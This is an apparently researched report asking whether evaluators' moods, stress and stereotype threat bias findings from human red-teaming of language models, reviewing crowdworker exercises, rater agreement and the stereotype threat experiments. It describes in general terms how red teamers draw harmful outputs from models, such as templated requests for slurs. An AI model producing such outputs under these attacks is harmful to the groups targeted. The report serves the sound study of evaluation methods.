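# Does the psychological state of human evaluators systematically bias red-team findings?

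## How human red teaming produces a finding

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a plan or a system to find its flaws before an enemy exploits them or they cause an accident. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation used red for the Soviet Union in simulations it ran for the US government, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency set up red teams to test the security of classified systems. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now red-team their large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A red teamer writes prompts meant to draw harmful responses from the model, such as instructions for a weapon or abuse aimed at an ethnic group, and records the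 results.

Software now does much of the probing. In 2026, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of chip time on automated searches for ways around the safeguards of its GPT-5.6 models. Human experts and outside testers also worked on those models, and that September OpenAI still tested GPT-6 Astra on requests that came partly from human red teamers.

In this report, evaluators are the people who red-team a model and the raters who score its output. Their psychological states are temporary conditions such as mood, tiredness and worry about how others see them. A red-team finding can be a single flaw, a severity rating, a success rate or an overall verdict. Whether psychological states distort a finding depends on how it is produced.

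### From the first probe to the written report

To produce a finding, someone chooses what to probe, keeps trying different attacks, rates the output, and writes the report. An exercise that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, ran in 2022 shows all four steps. Even its largest model is primitive by today's standards, but Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) documented the procedure in unusual detail in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* and released the data. They recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, most of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform, and asked them to hold open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and "make the AI behave badly". The workers made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes and four types. Each worker got a model at random and did not know which one.

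Workers largely chose what to probe. Anthropic gave them a short list of example topics and encouraged them to stay within their own tolerance for upsetting material. This was meant to protect workers, but it also let their feelings on the day affect which topics were covered. Someone already distressed might avoid violence, and someone preoccupied with her religion might either look for slurs against it or avoid them. Nobody measured either tendency, but the coverage did have gaps. Workers never attacked the models' ability to write computer code, and Anthropic's own staff knew of a role-play attack that was missing from the released data. Ganguli and colleagues suspected that the code attacks were missing because of a shortage of domain experts and deliberately loose instructions, which is a simpler explanation than mood. Whatever the cause, success rates don't show these gaps because they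 include only the attacks that workers tried.

The next factor is how long a worker persists. Most conversations lasted between one and four turns. At every turn the worker saw two replies from the model and picked the more harmful one. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so they could earn more per hour by working faster. Some reused a template, repeatedly asking for an insulting term for one group or another that began with a given letter. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six exercises, including this one, and found that crowdsourced teams short of time kept to areas where harmful output was easy to produce. A tired or discouraged worker could also be expected to stop early or repeat what worked, and so miss a flaw that took six attempts to find. Mild pressure might make another worker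 search harder. Researchers cannot tell from a transcript alone whether a worker was tired or responding sensibly to the pay.

The attacks were also unevenly spread across workers, with about 80% coming from roughly 50 people. Some workers were much better than others at eliciting harmful responses. Ganguli and colleagues checked whether these differences drove their results by fitting a statistical model with a separate term for each worker, and the main results held. Because each worker's term is constant, the check accounts for lasting differences between workers but not for changes in a worker's mood from day to day.

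At the end of each conversation, the red teamers rated their own success from 0 to 4. They reported succeeding about 35% of the time. Anthropic left "harmful" undefined because the concept is complex and subjective, so each worker had to decide how bad a reply must be to count, and their psychological state could shift that threshold. An irritated worker, or one who wants something to show for a long conversation, may count a borderline reply as a success even while seeing the same things in it as a calmer worker would. This is a criterion shift, a change in the threshold for calling something harmful without a change in the ability to tell worse cases from milder ones.

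Many red-teaming papers still do not define harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harmfulness and only five developed their own. Thirteen used human annotators. Many more used automated scorers, which are not affected by mood but produce results that differ from one scorer to another.

Evaluators also still grade their own work, now often against a written rubric. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the company's tests of the model, describes experts in chemical and biological defence who developed attack scenarios with the model and then rated how much it had helped, from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). Two chemistry experts judged the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while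 a third gave it 0. The experts differed in knowledge and may have asked for quite different things, so there is no particular reason to attribute the disagreement to anyone's state of mind. But with only three chemistry raters, if one expert's state of mind did skew a rating, it would affect a third of the chemistry evidence.

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual report, in which each red teamer submits the prompts and outputs, a category, a risk level (such as low, medium or high) and notes on how they chose that level. Company staff, who have psychological states of their own, then decide whether an existing policy covers the example and whether the output violates it. Feffer and colleagues found no standard for what a company should disclose afterwards.

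The writers of a study also choose its measure, and in Ganguli and colleagues' 2022 study at Anthropic, the choice changed the result. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with model size. The second measure was a harmlessness score from a preference model, a program trained to predict which of two replies people will find less harmful. On that score, among the models Anthropic had trained with human feedback, larger ones were harder to attack. The study reported both measures, but its abstract leads with the trend. The automated score was not fully independent of the workers' judgment, because the preference model had learned from red teamers' choices between pairs of replies. A leaning that many workers shared when making those choices could have passed into the score.

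### How far the raters agreed

Anthropic later asked three fresh reviewers to rate each of 1,000 transcripts on the same five-point scale. To measure agreement, Ganguli and colleagues used Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that luck alone would produce:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the share of pairs of ratings that agree, and P_e is the share that would agree if the raters assigned the same mix of scores at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

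Kappa among the original red teamer and the three reviewers was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to yes or no, counting a 3 or a 4 as a success, and to 0.55 when they also excluded the person who had carried out the attack. If raters call 35% of transcripts successful, two people scoring at random in that proportion would agree on 0.35² + 0.65² of the transcripts, or about 55%. A kappa of 0.49 would then mean that they agree on about 77% and disagree on nearly one in four.

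So something about the raters could have had a large effect on their ratings. Kappa cannot identify what it was, and it may not detect an effect that all raters share. If a long shift made every rater equally harsh, they would still agree with one another and kappa might not change.

### States, traits, groups and tasks

Raters can disagree for reasons unrelated to their psychological state. A state effect is temporary, such as when a rater is harsher than usual after a sleepless night. Consistent harshness is a trait, and if older raters score more severely than younger ones, that is a demographic difference. Identity salience, meaning how much a group membership is on a person's mind at a given moment, is closely related to demographic differences but is a state, because it can change while the membership stays the same. For example, a question about gender just before a rating task can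 make a woman more aware of being a woman.

Task design is another strong source of variation. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports harm ratings that shifted by 100 points when the same dangerous content was worded differently. Such shifts can occur even when the raters' psychological state stays the same.

Temporary states and lasting traits require different evidence. An experimenter can randomly assign people to a stressed or calm condition and compare them, or test the same person twice, but cannot assign age or temperament. A study showing that raters of different ages or temperaments give different ratings therefore does not show whether stress would change their ratings. The 2022 data cannot show this either. Only 115 of the 324 workers completed the demographic survey, and they did so anonymously, so Ganguli and colleagues could not link even lasting traits to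 the attacks. A well-being survey covered how reviewers felt about the work but did not test whether those feelings affected their ratings.

### Bias, noise and the exact question

An evaluator's state can alter a rating without biasing the finding. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats the attack success rate (the share of attempts judged to have produced harmful output) as an estimate of an underlying quantity, and identifies sampling variation and systematic mismeasurement as possible sources of error. Sampling variation is noise, while systematic mismeasurement is bias, which collecting more of the same data does not correct.

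For example, suppose individual ratings of one transcript have a standard deviation of 1 point. The mean of 100 independent ratings then has a typical error of 1/√100, or 0.1 points. Now suppose all 100 raters are anxious and anxiety raises every rating by 0.3 points. The mean is 0.3 points too high, and it would still be 0.3 points too high with 10,000 anxious raters. If anxiety instead raised half the ratings by 0.3 points and lowered the other half by the same amount, the mean would not change.

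Calling a rating "too high" assumes that there is a correct one, which is open to challenge. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* and argue that people construct harmfulness through their choices of prompts, categories and metrics, rather than discovering it. They may well be right, but researchers can still test whether an evaluator's state affects ratings by comparing how people in two different states rate the same transcript, which doesn't require knowing the true score.

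Averaging also helps less than the number of workers or attacks suggests when a few people do most of the work. If 50 of 324 workers supply 80% of the attacks, the workers' individual quirks cancel out, at best, about as well as they would among 77 people contributing equally. A bad week for a dozen prolific workers could therefore affect the results even in a data set of nearly 39,000 attacks. Random assignment partly protects comparisons between models, since a worker's mood should affect attacks on all of them equally. The protection was incomplete in 2022 because Anthropic built two of its four model types with data from earlier attacks on another type, so the workers cannot have attacked all four over exactly the same period.

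A psychological state biases red-team findings only if it shifts them in a predictable direction and the shift remains after results are aggregated into the report. Aggregation includes applying cut-offs as well as averaging. If success means a rating of 3 or above, a mood that raises ratings from 1 to 2 doesn't change the success rate, but each rating it raises from 2 to 3 adds a success.

### Reading the psychological evidence

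Much of the evidence on psychological states comes from psychology, where researchers usually report results as an effect size. The effect size *d* is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If stressed raters average 2.3, calm raters average 2.0 and the standard deviation is 1, then *d* is 0.3. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. At 0.3, the two groups overlap heavily. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 62% of stressed raters would score above the calm average, compared with 50% if stress had no effect.

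Published effect sizes tend to be too big because journals have preferred positive results and researchers have left the others unpublished. This publication bias is worst for small experiments. With 20 people in each of two groups, a difference is statistically significant by the usual threshold only when the observed *d* is about 0.64 or more. If the true effect is 0.2 and journals publish only significant results, every published study of that size will overstate the effect at least threefold.

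A registered report removes the incentive because reviewers assess the question and methods before the researchers collect data, and the journal commits to publishing the result whatever it is. A meta-analysis combines the effect sizes of existing studies into an average that gives more weight to more precise studies. It can detect an effect that each study was too small to establish. But any publication bias in the studies also affects the average, and the statistical corrections for that bias depend on assumptions about which results are missing. One large registered report can therefore be better evidence than a meta-analysis of fifty small experiments.

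## Three views of the evaluator's state

Few researchers have argued directly about whether an evaluator's psychological state distorts red-team findings. Most of the relevant arguments come from work on other subjects, such as test scores, computer break-ins or the working conditions of red teamers. This work supports three views. The first is that evaluators' states matter. The second is that the states psychologists induce in experiments have effects too weak to worry about. The third is that who the evaluators are and what they are told to do matter far more than how they feel on a given day.

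### States matter

This view draws heavily on research into stereotype threat, the worry that one will confirm a negative stereotype about one's group or be judged by it. Mary Murphy, in *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*, defends the theory, which her doctoral adviser Claude Steele developed in the 1990s. Combined with work on computer security and on red teamers themselves, it gives this argument:

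1. Some situations remind people of a group they belong to and make them worry about being judged by its stereotypes.
2. Under some conditions, that worry changes what they do.
3. Cues in an attacker's surroundings can push even skilled attackers into predictable mistakes.
4. Red-teaming a language model is open-ended and emotionally loaded, and it draws on the tester's own experience, so feelings have more room to affect it than they would a fixed procedure.
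5. Evaluators who share a state may therefore search or score in the same direction, which would bias their findings.

Murphy describes stereotype threat as an experience nearly everyone has in some setting. She says it lowers performance only when the stakes are high, the test is very hard and the stereotype is on the person's mind. On an easy test, people under threat may do better because they want to prove the stereotype wrong.

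The third claim comes from cyberpsychology, which *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues) describes as a way to understand, anticipate and influence attackers. The US intelligence research agency IARPA has funded a programme, ReSCIND, to use attackers' mental limitations against them, though *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (2025) calls the study of attackers' cognitive states a young field. Beltz, Chen and colleagues planted cues such as decoy files in a simulated company network, and *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025) reports that hackers made less progress. The paper lists emotion and stress among the things that distort an attacker's reasoning, but the researchers did not induce either one. Their result is only indirect evidence about the effects of mood, because a decoy file gives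 the attacker false information about the network and a bad mood does not.

On the fourth claim, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) points out that a red teamer may have to take on the persona of a harasser or a terrorist, invent a plan for that person and then judge the output. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) adds that good testing depends on the tester's experiences, expertise and identities. Both papers argue for protecting workers' mental health, but the claim that distress makes findings less accurate goes beyond their arguments. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to that claim. It suggests that red teamers' identities and workplaces may influence AI systems in unexpected ways, and that resilience may affect how well people cope with the work. However,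 identity and resilience are mostly lasting characteristics rather than temporary states.

So the conclusion goes beyond what any of these researchers argue. It also requires the bias to have a predictable direction. Murphy does not discuss red teaming, but her account suggests two possibilities. A woman on a mostly male security team who feels that colleagues doubt her ability might work harder at easy attacks and do worse at difficult ones, so she would report more simple flaws and fewer subtle ones. A White rater who worries about seeming racist, a worry Murphy also mentions, might score racist output more harshly than she otherwise would.

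### Induced states are weak causes

Sceptics reply that psychologists have been trying to induce states like these for decades, and that the results have held up badly:

1. The most striking effects came from small studies, at a time when journals preferred positive results and researchers had a lot of freedom in analysing their data.
2. When researchers ran larger studies and fixed the methods in advance, the effects shrank or disappeared.
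3. Effects are also smaller in studies that look more like the real situations they are meant to represent.
4. An experiment can show that a cause sometimes has an effect without showing that it has much effect outside the laboratory.
5. Without direct evidence, then, nobody should expect a passing state to change a red-team finding by much, or build an evaluation protocol around it.

The psychologist Lee Jussim (2015) makes the first two claims about stereotype threat in *Is Stereotype Threat Overcooked, Overstated, and Oversold?*, relying partly on a meta-analysis by Flore and Wicherts. The sceptics' best single piece of evidence is *Registered Replication Report* by Stoevenbelt and colleagues (2026), who repeated a well-known experiment on women's mathematics scores eight times and found almost no effect. Michael Inzlicht, who made part of his reputation studying stereotype threat, has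 also come to doubt it, and has written that many in his field used methods that were, "in hindsight, borderline dishonest".

*Unjustified generalization*, a critique of how psychologists apply laboratory results, reports that stereotype threat effects get smaller as studies come to resemble high-stakes testing. More broadly, it argues that experimenters often design a study to show that something can happen, then discuss it as though they had measured how much it matters.

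These sceptics write about test scores, not AI, so the fifth claim again extends their arguments. *On the Limits of Contextual Malleability in Cognitive Performance*, a commentary on the 2026 replication, comes closest to the claim, arguing that brief changes in context usually have smaller and less general effects than psychologists assumed. Inzlicht (2025), in *Does Data Matter in Psychology?*, also doubts ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use. If he is right, an organiser shouldn't assume that a rater who has spent the morning restraining herself will score differently in the afternoon. That still wouldn't show that a sleepless night, or months of reading violent text, has no effect on her.

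Murphy replies that many failed replications did not test the theory fairly, because the test was too easy or the participants didn't much care about the identity in question. She also thinks the culture has changed since the 1990s, partly because schools and families took the research seriously. In a comment on her essay, one of Steele's early collaborators adds that the theory began as an explanation of Black students' achievement in school, and that successful classroom programmes count as evidence for it. They may be right about all of this. But the commentary on the replication calls for the theory's defenders to say in advance when an effect should appear, and red teaming needs those predictions. If researchers can identify the conditions only after seeing the results, an organiser can't know which sessions to distrust.

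Researchers disagree partly over what stereotype threat theory predicts. Inzlicht (2026), in *Is Stereotype Threat Just Vibes Now?*, complains that the theory used to explain gaps in test scores and now describes how people feel in uncomfortable settings. Murphy answers that the feeling and the drop in performance were always separate things. For the question of whether findings are biased, only changes in behaviour matter. If a red teamer feels threatened but still finds the same flaws and gives them the same scores, the threat is no reason to doubt her report, though her employer still has a reason to look after her.

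The sceptics' argument is weakest on harm ratings. Their best evidence comes from mathematics tests, which measure whether participants can find the right answer. A rater deciding whether a reply is a 2 or a 3 is setting a threshold, and mood might shift a threshold more easily than it changes an ability. Null results on test scores are therefore weaker evidence about raters than about red teamers attempting a difficult attack.

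### People and instructions matter more

Someone could accept that moods have effects and still think them a distraction. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Evaluators differ in lasting ways, such as their knowledge, values and experience of discrimination, and so they notice different harms and disagree about what counts as harmful.
2. The organisers decide who takes part, how long they get and what they are told, and these choices largely determine which harms they look for.
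3. Differences of these kinds are much larger than the effects of a change in one person's mood.
4. Anyone trying to explain or reduce differences between findings should therefore look first at the team and its instructions.

Feffer and colleagues argue for the first two claims. In the exercises they reviewed, crowdworkers and volunteers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two developers described red-teaming that lasted six or seven months. Teams with that much time can look for harms that no crowdworker could reach, whatever their mood. Detailed instructions steer people towards problems the organisers already had in mind, while vague ones may lead them to flaws that matter little in practice. An internal team may also have a conflict of interest that stops it from ever recommending that the company hold back a model.

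Disagreement over values is common as well. Feffer and colleagues classified 104 research papers on red teaming and related attacks, and 69 of them dealt only with harms that people may define differently, such as hate speech. Even calm raters could disagree about those. Gillespie and colleagues warn that AI companies could repeat the mistake of social media companies that first relied on their own employees to spot harmful content and often underestimated what women and minorities faced. STAR, a procedure for red-teaming language models, and research by Maarten Sap and colleagues on how people label offensive text also emphasize evaluators' identities and how the work is set up.

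*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), a study from South Korea, shows why evaluators' lasting knowledge might matter. It recruited students and graduates of regional universities, whom Koreans often look down on as *jibangdae*. Employers may rate them below graduates of elite universities for identical work. Because this prejudice passes for a belief in merit, outsiders can easily overlook it in a model's output, and the people it targets may be better placed to notice it.

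A red teamer recruited because she attended a regional university knows why she was invited, and the invitation may put her university on her mind. If she finds more flaws than an outsider does, the cause could be either what she knows from her background or her heightened awareness of it. Researchers could separate the two by recruiting graduates of regional universities and mentioning their background to only half of them before the exercise.

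Nobody in this group has shown that the third claim in the argument is true. Feffer and colleagues did not compare team composition with mood. Their list of questions for organisers covers expertise, incentives, blind spots and time limits, but not how the red teamers feel. They may have thought feelings unimportant, or not considered them.

### What would settle the disagreement

The three views can overlap. A sceptic about induced states and someone who thinks states matter can both agree that instructions matter. They disagree on five questions, and evidence on one is often little help in answering another.

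1. Does identity salience change performance? A large registered experiment would be the best test, provided that Murphy and her critics agreed beforehand that it met the theory's conditions. A clear effect should make the sceptics reconsider, and a null result should lead the theory's defenders to give up the claim about performance, though not the claim about experience. When Murphy wrote her essay, researchers were still working on a large study of Black students' test scores. A critic replying to her offered to bet that the average effect would come out below a correlation of 0.1, which corresponds to a *d* of about 0.2. People who emphasise team composition have less at stake here, but an effect would suggest that some apparent differences between groups depend on the setting.

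2. Do stress and mood change search or judgement? Stereotype threat could fail completely without settling this, because stress may work in other ways. The useful experiments assign people to a stressed or a calm condition and record how widely they search, when they give up and where they set their thresholds. If large studies kept finding shifts in the same direction, the general scepticism about induced states would be too broad. Shifts that changed direction from one study to the next would be a problem for anyone predicting systematic bias.

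3. Do such changes appear in skilled adversarial work? Experts may have routines that protect them from a bad day. *No evidence for meaningful stereotype threat effects in tournament chess players*, an analysis of more than 118,000 games, favours the sceptics. On the other side, *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) reports that professional red teamers who believed a network contained deception were more likely to express confusion, self-doubt and frustration. That shows states arising during the work, but the states might be a consequence of how the attack was going. Randomly assigning professionals to different states before they attack the same target would be more convincing. If their results matched, the case for states would have to retreat to novices and crowdworkers. If they differed, experience would not be the safeguard that sceptics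 might hope for.

4. Do they appear in harm ratings? Here raters in different states would score the same transcripts under the same instructions. A shared criterion shift would support the view that states matter. If the scores differed only between raters with different backgrounds or values, that would favour looking at who the raters are.

5. Are they large beside other sources of variation? An experiment could vary the raters' state, their background and their instructions all at once and compare the effects. If a change of instructions moved the success rate by 20 percentage points and stress moved it by one, organisers would be right to spend their effort on the instructions. If the two effects were similar, the case for looking first at the team and its instructions would lose its main premise. The choice of measure matters, though. With equal numbers of stressed and calm raters,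 a *d* of 0.2 accounts for only about 1% of the variance in scores, which sounds negligible next to the disagreement between individuals. Yet if everyone on a panel is stressed, the panel's average moves by a fifth of a standard deviation. An organiser comparing two models tested months apart can keep the instructions the same. Keeping the panel's mood the same is harder, so even a fairly small effect could matter to that comparison.

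## The original stereotype threat experiments

The claim that identity salience changes performance rests largely on a few psychology experiments published between 1995 and 2005. Steele (1997) stated the theory behind them strongly. He argued that stereotype threat "hampers" the achievement of people who care about doing well in a field, and he expected it to interfere directly when they were taking an exam or speaking in class.

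### Black students and a verbal test

Steele and Aronson (1995), in *Stereotype Threat and the Intellectual Test Performance of African Americans*, began with 114 Black and White undergraduates at Stanford. Everyone had 30 minutes for the same 30 verbal problems, most of them from study guides for the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test used for US postgraduate admissions. Only about 30% of people in earlier samples had solved them. Steele and Aronson told a third of the students that this was a "genuine test" of their verbal abilities and limitations. They told the rest that they were studying how people solve problems and would not evaluate anyone's ability, and they asked half of those students to treat the test as a challenge. The instructions did not mention race. The idea was that Black students who got stuck would have a stereotype to explain their difficulty only if they thought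 the test measured ability.

Black students who thought the test measured ability did worse than Black students in the other two groups, and worse than White students who had heard the same description. But the theory also requires an interaction, in which the description affects Black students' scores more than White students' scores. That interaction was far from significant (p < 0.19, where the usual cut-off is 0.05). It came closer when Steele and Aronson left out the challenge group (p < 0.08).

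They then ran a similar experiment on 40 women, with ten in each group, and this time the interaction was clear. Black women who thought the test measured ability finished about 12 questions, compared with 18 or 19 for Black women who had heard the other description. They also spent an average of 94 seconds on each of the first five questions, compared with 71 for the other group.

Another of their experiments bears more directly on identity salience. All 44 students heard that the test did not measure ability. Just before the test, they filled in a short form about their age, year, main subject, siblings and parents' education. Half of the forms also asked for their race. Black students who had to state their race got fewer answers right than Black students who did not. When Steele and Aronson repeated the comparison with Black students only, those who stated their race averaged 4.4 correct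 answers and the others averaged 7.7. If the two groups were the same size, that is a *d* of about 1.05, which is very large. However, with ten people in each group, only a very large observed effect, a *d* of about 0.94 or more, would have been significant.

The students often said that the race question was unremarkable because it is so common on forms. On a questionnaire after the test, Black students who had answered it reported no more stereotype threat than those who had not. White students completed about 20 questions when the form asked for their race and 13 when it did not, while Black students completed about 12 when it asked and 15 when it did not. White students therefore accounted for roughly two thirds of the interaction in the number of questions completed. *Stereotypes Often Impair Intellectual Performance*, a later account of the research published by the Society for Personality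 and Social Psychology, omits this and says the question had no effect on White students. If the difference among White students was real, an identity question might change the behaviour of evaluators whom nobody expects to feel threatened.

### What the adjusted scores mean

Steele and Aronson compared Black and White students' test scores after adjusting for their earlier scores on the verbal part of the SAT, the American college entrance test. In the first experiment, the Black students had averaged 592 on the verbal SAT and the White students 632. Suppose that every 40 extra SAT points predict one more correct answer on the new test. If White students then averaged 12 correct answers and Black students 11, their adjusted scores would be equal, even though the White students had answered more questions correctly.

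Many people missed this adjustment, and Heckman (2023) points out in lecture notes that the television programme *Frontline* was among those that did not mention it. The experiments suggested that removing the threat left a gap between Black and White students of about the size their earlier scores predicted. They did not show that the two groups would score the same without the threat.

Adjusting for earlier SAT scores helps because, with only ten or eleven people in a group, chance can easily put the stronger students in one condition. But the adjustment assumes that the same SAT score reflects the same ability for everyone, and the theory suggests that threat may have lowered some people's SAT scores too. Steele and Aronson replied that their highly selected students were unlikely to have found the SAT very frustrating, and that any such distortion would have made the gap under threat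 look smaller. *Can Stereotype Threat Explain the Gender Gap in Mathematics Performance and Achievement?* (Stoet and Geary, 2012) counted adjustment as a confound in later experiments on women.

For red teaming, the comparison within a group matters more than the gap between groups, because an organiser wants to know whether the same sort of person would find fewer flaws under threat than without it.

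### Women and mathematics

Spencer, Steele and Quinn extended the theory to women in 1999. In their first experiment, on 56 students, the gap between men and women depended on whether the mathematics problems were difficult or easy, as they had predicted. In the second, on 54 students, it depended on whether they described the test as gender neutral. They had planned to use two tests in that experiment, but nobody could solve the problems on one, so they reported the other. A third experiment, on 67 less highly selected students, gave a similar result.

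Replication Index's *A Replicability Analysis of Spencer, Steele, and Quinn's seminal article* later recalculated the six main results and found p-values between 0.014 and 0.051. Small experiments on a real effect normally produce more varied p-values, including some that are clearly not significant, so this narrow range is a reason to suspect that the published effects are too large.

Johns, Schmader and Martens (2005), in *Knowing Is Half the Battle*, tried to remove the threat as well as create it, in an experiment that Stoevenbelt and colleagues later repeated. Johns and colleagues gave statistics students 20 minutes for 30 GRE word problems and analysed the results of the White students, 75 women and 42 men. A recording told one group they would do a problem-solving exercise. It told another group they would take a standardized test for a study of gender differences in mathematics, and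 this group also marked their gender on the test. The remaining students heard the same description as the second group, followed by a short explanation of stereotype threat, which told women that any anxiety they felt might come from the stereotype and have nothing to do with their ability.

After adjustment for SAT scores, the share of attempted problems that students got right was:

| What students heard | Women | Men |
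|---|---|---|
| A problem-solving exercise | 58% | 53% |
| A test for a study of gender differences | 36% | 64% |
| The same, with stereotype threat explained | 53% | 56% |

The *Registered Replication Report* gives the original effect of threat as *d* = −0.82 among 45 women, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.45 to −0.18. Johns and colleagues report 0.82 alongside their comparison of the women who had heard the explanation with those who had heard only about gender differences. Whichever comparison the figure describes, the interval runs from an effect too small for most experiments to detect to one large enough to notice in a classroom.

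The result also depended on how they scored the test. They used the share of attempted problems that students got right. When they used the number of correct answers, adjusted for guessing, the interaction was only marginal (p = 0.07). Including non-White students weakened the main result somewhat.

The women who heard the explanation had good reason to think about the stereotype, but they still did well. So even on the original evidence, thinking about their identity was not enough to lower their scores. How the women interpreted their anxiety seemed to matter.

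### Two identities in the same person

*Stereotype Susceptibility* (Shih, Pittinsky and Ambady, 1999) tested whether an unfavourable stereotype lowers test scores and a favourable one raises them. The participants were Asian American women, who are stereotyped as good at mathematics because they are Asian and bad at it because they are women. Before a 12-question mathematics test, some answered questions about family and ethnicity, some about single-sex and mixed living arrangements, and some about neutral subjects such as how often they ate out. None of the questions mentioned mathematics or stereotypes.

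The women who had answered questions about ethnicity were the most accurate, and those who had answered questions about gender were the least accurate. The three groups included only 46 women in total, and the differences between the groups accounted for about 7% of the variation in accuracy, according to *A Replication Attempt of Stereotype Susceptibility*. The number of correct answers did not differ significantly between the groups. Shih and colleagues also tested 19 women in Canada, most of them recent immigrants, who they thought might not know the stereotypes. They did not find the same pattern and concluded that the stereotype mattered, not the identity itself. But 19 people are far too few to show that an effect is absent.

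A year later the favourable stereotype had the opposite effect. In *When Positive Stereotypes Threaten Intellectual Performance*, Cheryan and Bodenhausen (2000) asked Asian American women who cared about mathematics how central their race was to them, a much more direct reminder. These women then did worse than women who had answered questions about their personal identity. Perhaps a gentle reminder encourages people, while a blunt one makes them afraid of falling short. If so, the same identity can raise or lower performance depending on how someone brings it up, and an organiser who wants to correct for identity salience would have to know which effect it had.

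### How the cues work

The experimenters created threat in three main ways, often in combination. They described the test as a measure of ability, which made the stereotype relevant without naming a group; they asked participants about their race or gender, which brought the group to mind; or they told participants that groups differ, as Johns and colleagues did, which connected the group to the test directly. Telling people that groups differ can create threat even in those with no history of being thought bad at a subject. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes an experiment in which White male engineering students did worse at mathematics after hearing that the researchers wanted to know why Asian students were so gifted.

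In *Does Stereotype Threat Differentially Affect Cognitive Ability Test Performance*, a meta-analysis for her doctorate at Michigan State University, Nguyen (2006) found that more explicit cues did not consistently do more harm. For ethnic minorities, the average effect was −0.22 for subtle cues, −0.64 for moderately explicit ones and −0.41 for blatant ones. For women, subtle cues had the largest effect, at −0.24, against −0.17 and −0.18 for the other two. Attempts to remove the threat also had inconsistent results. Explicit reassurance seemed to help women, but among minorities, studies that used it showed larger stereotype threat effects than studies that used something subtler.

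A red-teaming exercise could easily include some of these cues by accident, in its sign-up form or its invitations.

### From threat to a lower score

The usual explanation of the effect is that a woman who gets stuck on a hard problem thinks of the stereotype, which triggers a physical stress response and makes her watch herself for signs that she is failing. She also tries to push the worry away. The stress, the self-monitoring and the effort to suppress worry all use up working memory, the limited capacity people have to hold and manipulate information while they think. This leaves her with enough for easy problems but not for hard ones.

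Steele and Aronson tested the first step. They had 68 students fill in missing letters to make words, after telling about two thirds of them to expect a difficult test. Black students who thought the test would measure ability made an average of 3.7 words related to race or racial stereotypes, compared with 2.1 for Black students who expected a test that would not measure it. Only a quarter of the Black students who expected an ability test gave their race when the form made it optional, while everyone in the other groups did. But none of the students took the test, so the experiment could not show that those who thought most about the stereotype did worst.

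The evidence for stress was mixed. The 40 women at Stanford reported no difference in anxiety, but in the small follow-up, Black students who had stated their race scored 48.5 on an anxiety scale from 20 to 80, compared with 40.5 for the others. *Stereotype Threat and Working Memory* notes that many later studies also found no difference in reported anxiety, although Blascovich and colleagues found in 2001 that African Americans' blood pressure rose under threat. People may not notice their own stress, or may not want to report it.

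Self-monitoring had less support. Steele and Aronson asked students about distracting thoughts in their first two experiments, and the answers did not differ with how the test was described. They inferred from the slow pace that students were switching their attention between the problem and how their struggles reflected on them, but students who were being careful would also have been slow. None of the four founding papers measured whether people suppressed their thoughts. Schmader and Johns reported in 2003 that threat reduces working memory, but the 2005 experiment on women did not measure working memory.

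Steele and Aronson tried to rule out a simpler explanation, low expectations. An experimenter asked students for their SAT scores, then told some that they should have little trouble with the test and others that they would struggle. These predictions made no difference to their test results. With only about 40 students in six groups, though, the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

Quinn and Spencer (2001), in *The Interference of Stereotype Threat with Women's Generation of Mathematical Problem-Solving Strategies*, studied how women come up with strategies for math problems. This is closer to red teaming, since a red teamer also has to think of an approach before she can carry it out. Men did better than women on word problems, but women did as well as men when the researchers presented the same problems as plain numbers. That fits the idea that the difficulty was in working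 out what to do, although this comparison did not vary stereotype threat.

If the explanation is right, a threatened red teamer should work more slowly and find fewer of the flaws that take several steps to reach, though she might still find them with more time. The theory does not predict how severely she would rate the flaws she found, because having less working memory does not in itself make anyone harsher or more lenient.

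### What researchers believed by 2006

By the mid-2000s, most psychologists regarded stereotype threat as well established. Johns and colleagues wrote that the vast majority of introductory social psychology textbooks discussed it. Steele and Aronson had suspected from the start that it contributed "powerfully" to group differences in standardized test scores.

Nguyen's average was smaller. Across experiments on women and ethnic minorities, people under threat scored 0.26 standard deviations lower than others in their own group, a small effect by the usual convention. She also compared groups with each other. Minorities scored 0.56 standard deviations below the majority when researchers did nothing about threat, 0.69 below when they created it and 0.38 below when they tried to remove it. Women scored below men by 0.26, 0.39 and 0.23 in the same three conditions.

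Difficult tests produced larger effects, as the theory predicts, averaging −0.43 for minorities and −0.36 for women. But women who identified strongly with mathematics showed a smaller effect (−0.29) than those who identified with it moderately (−0.52), the opposite of what the theory predicts.

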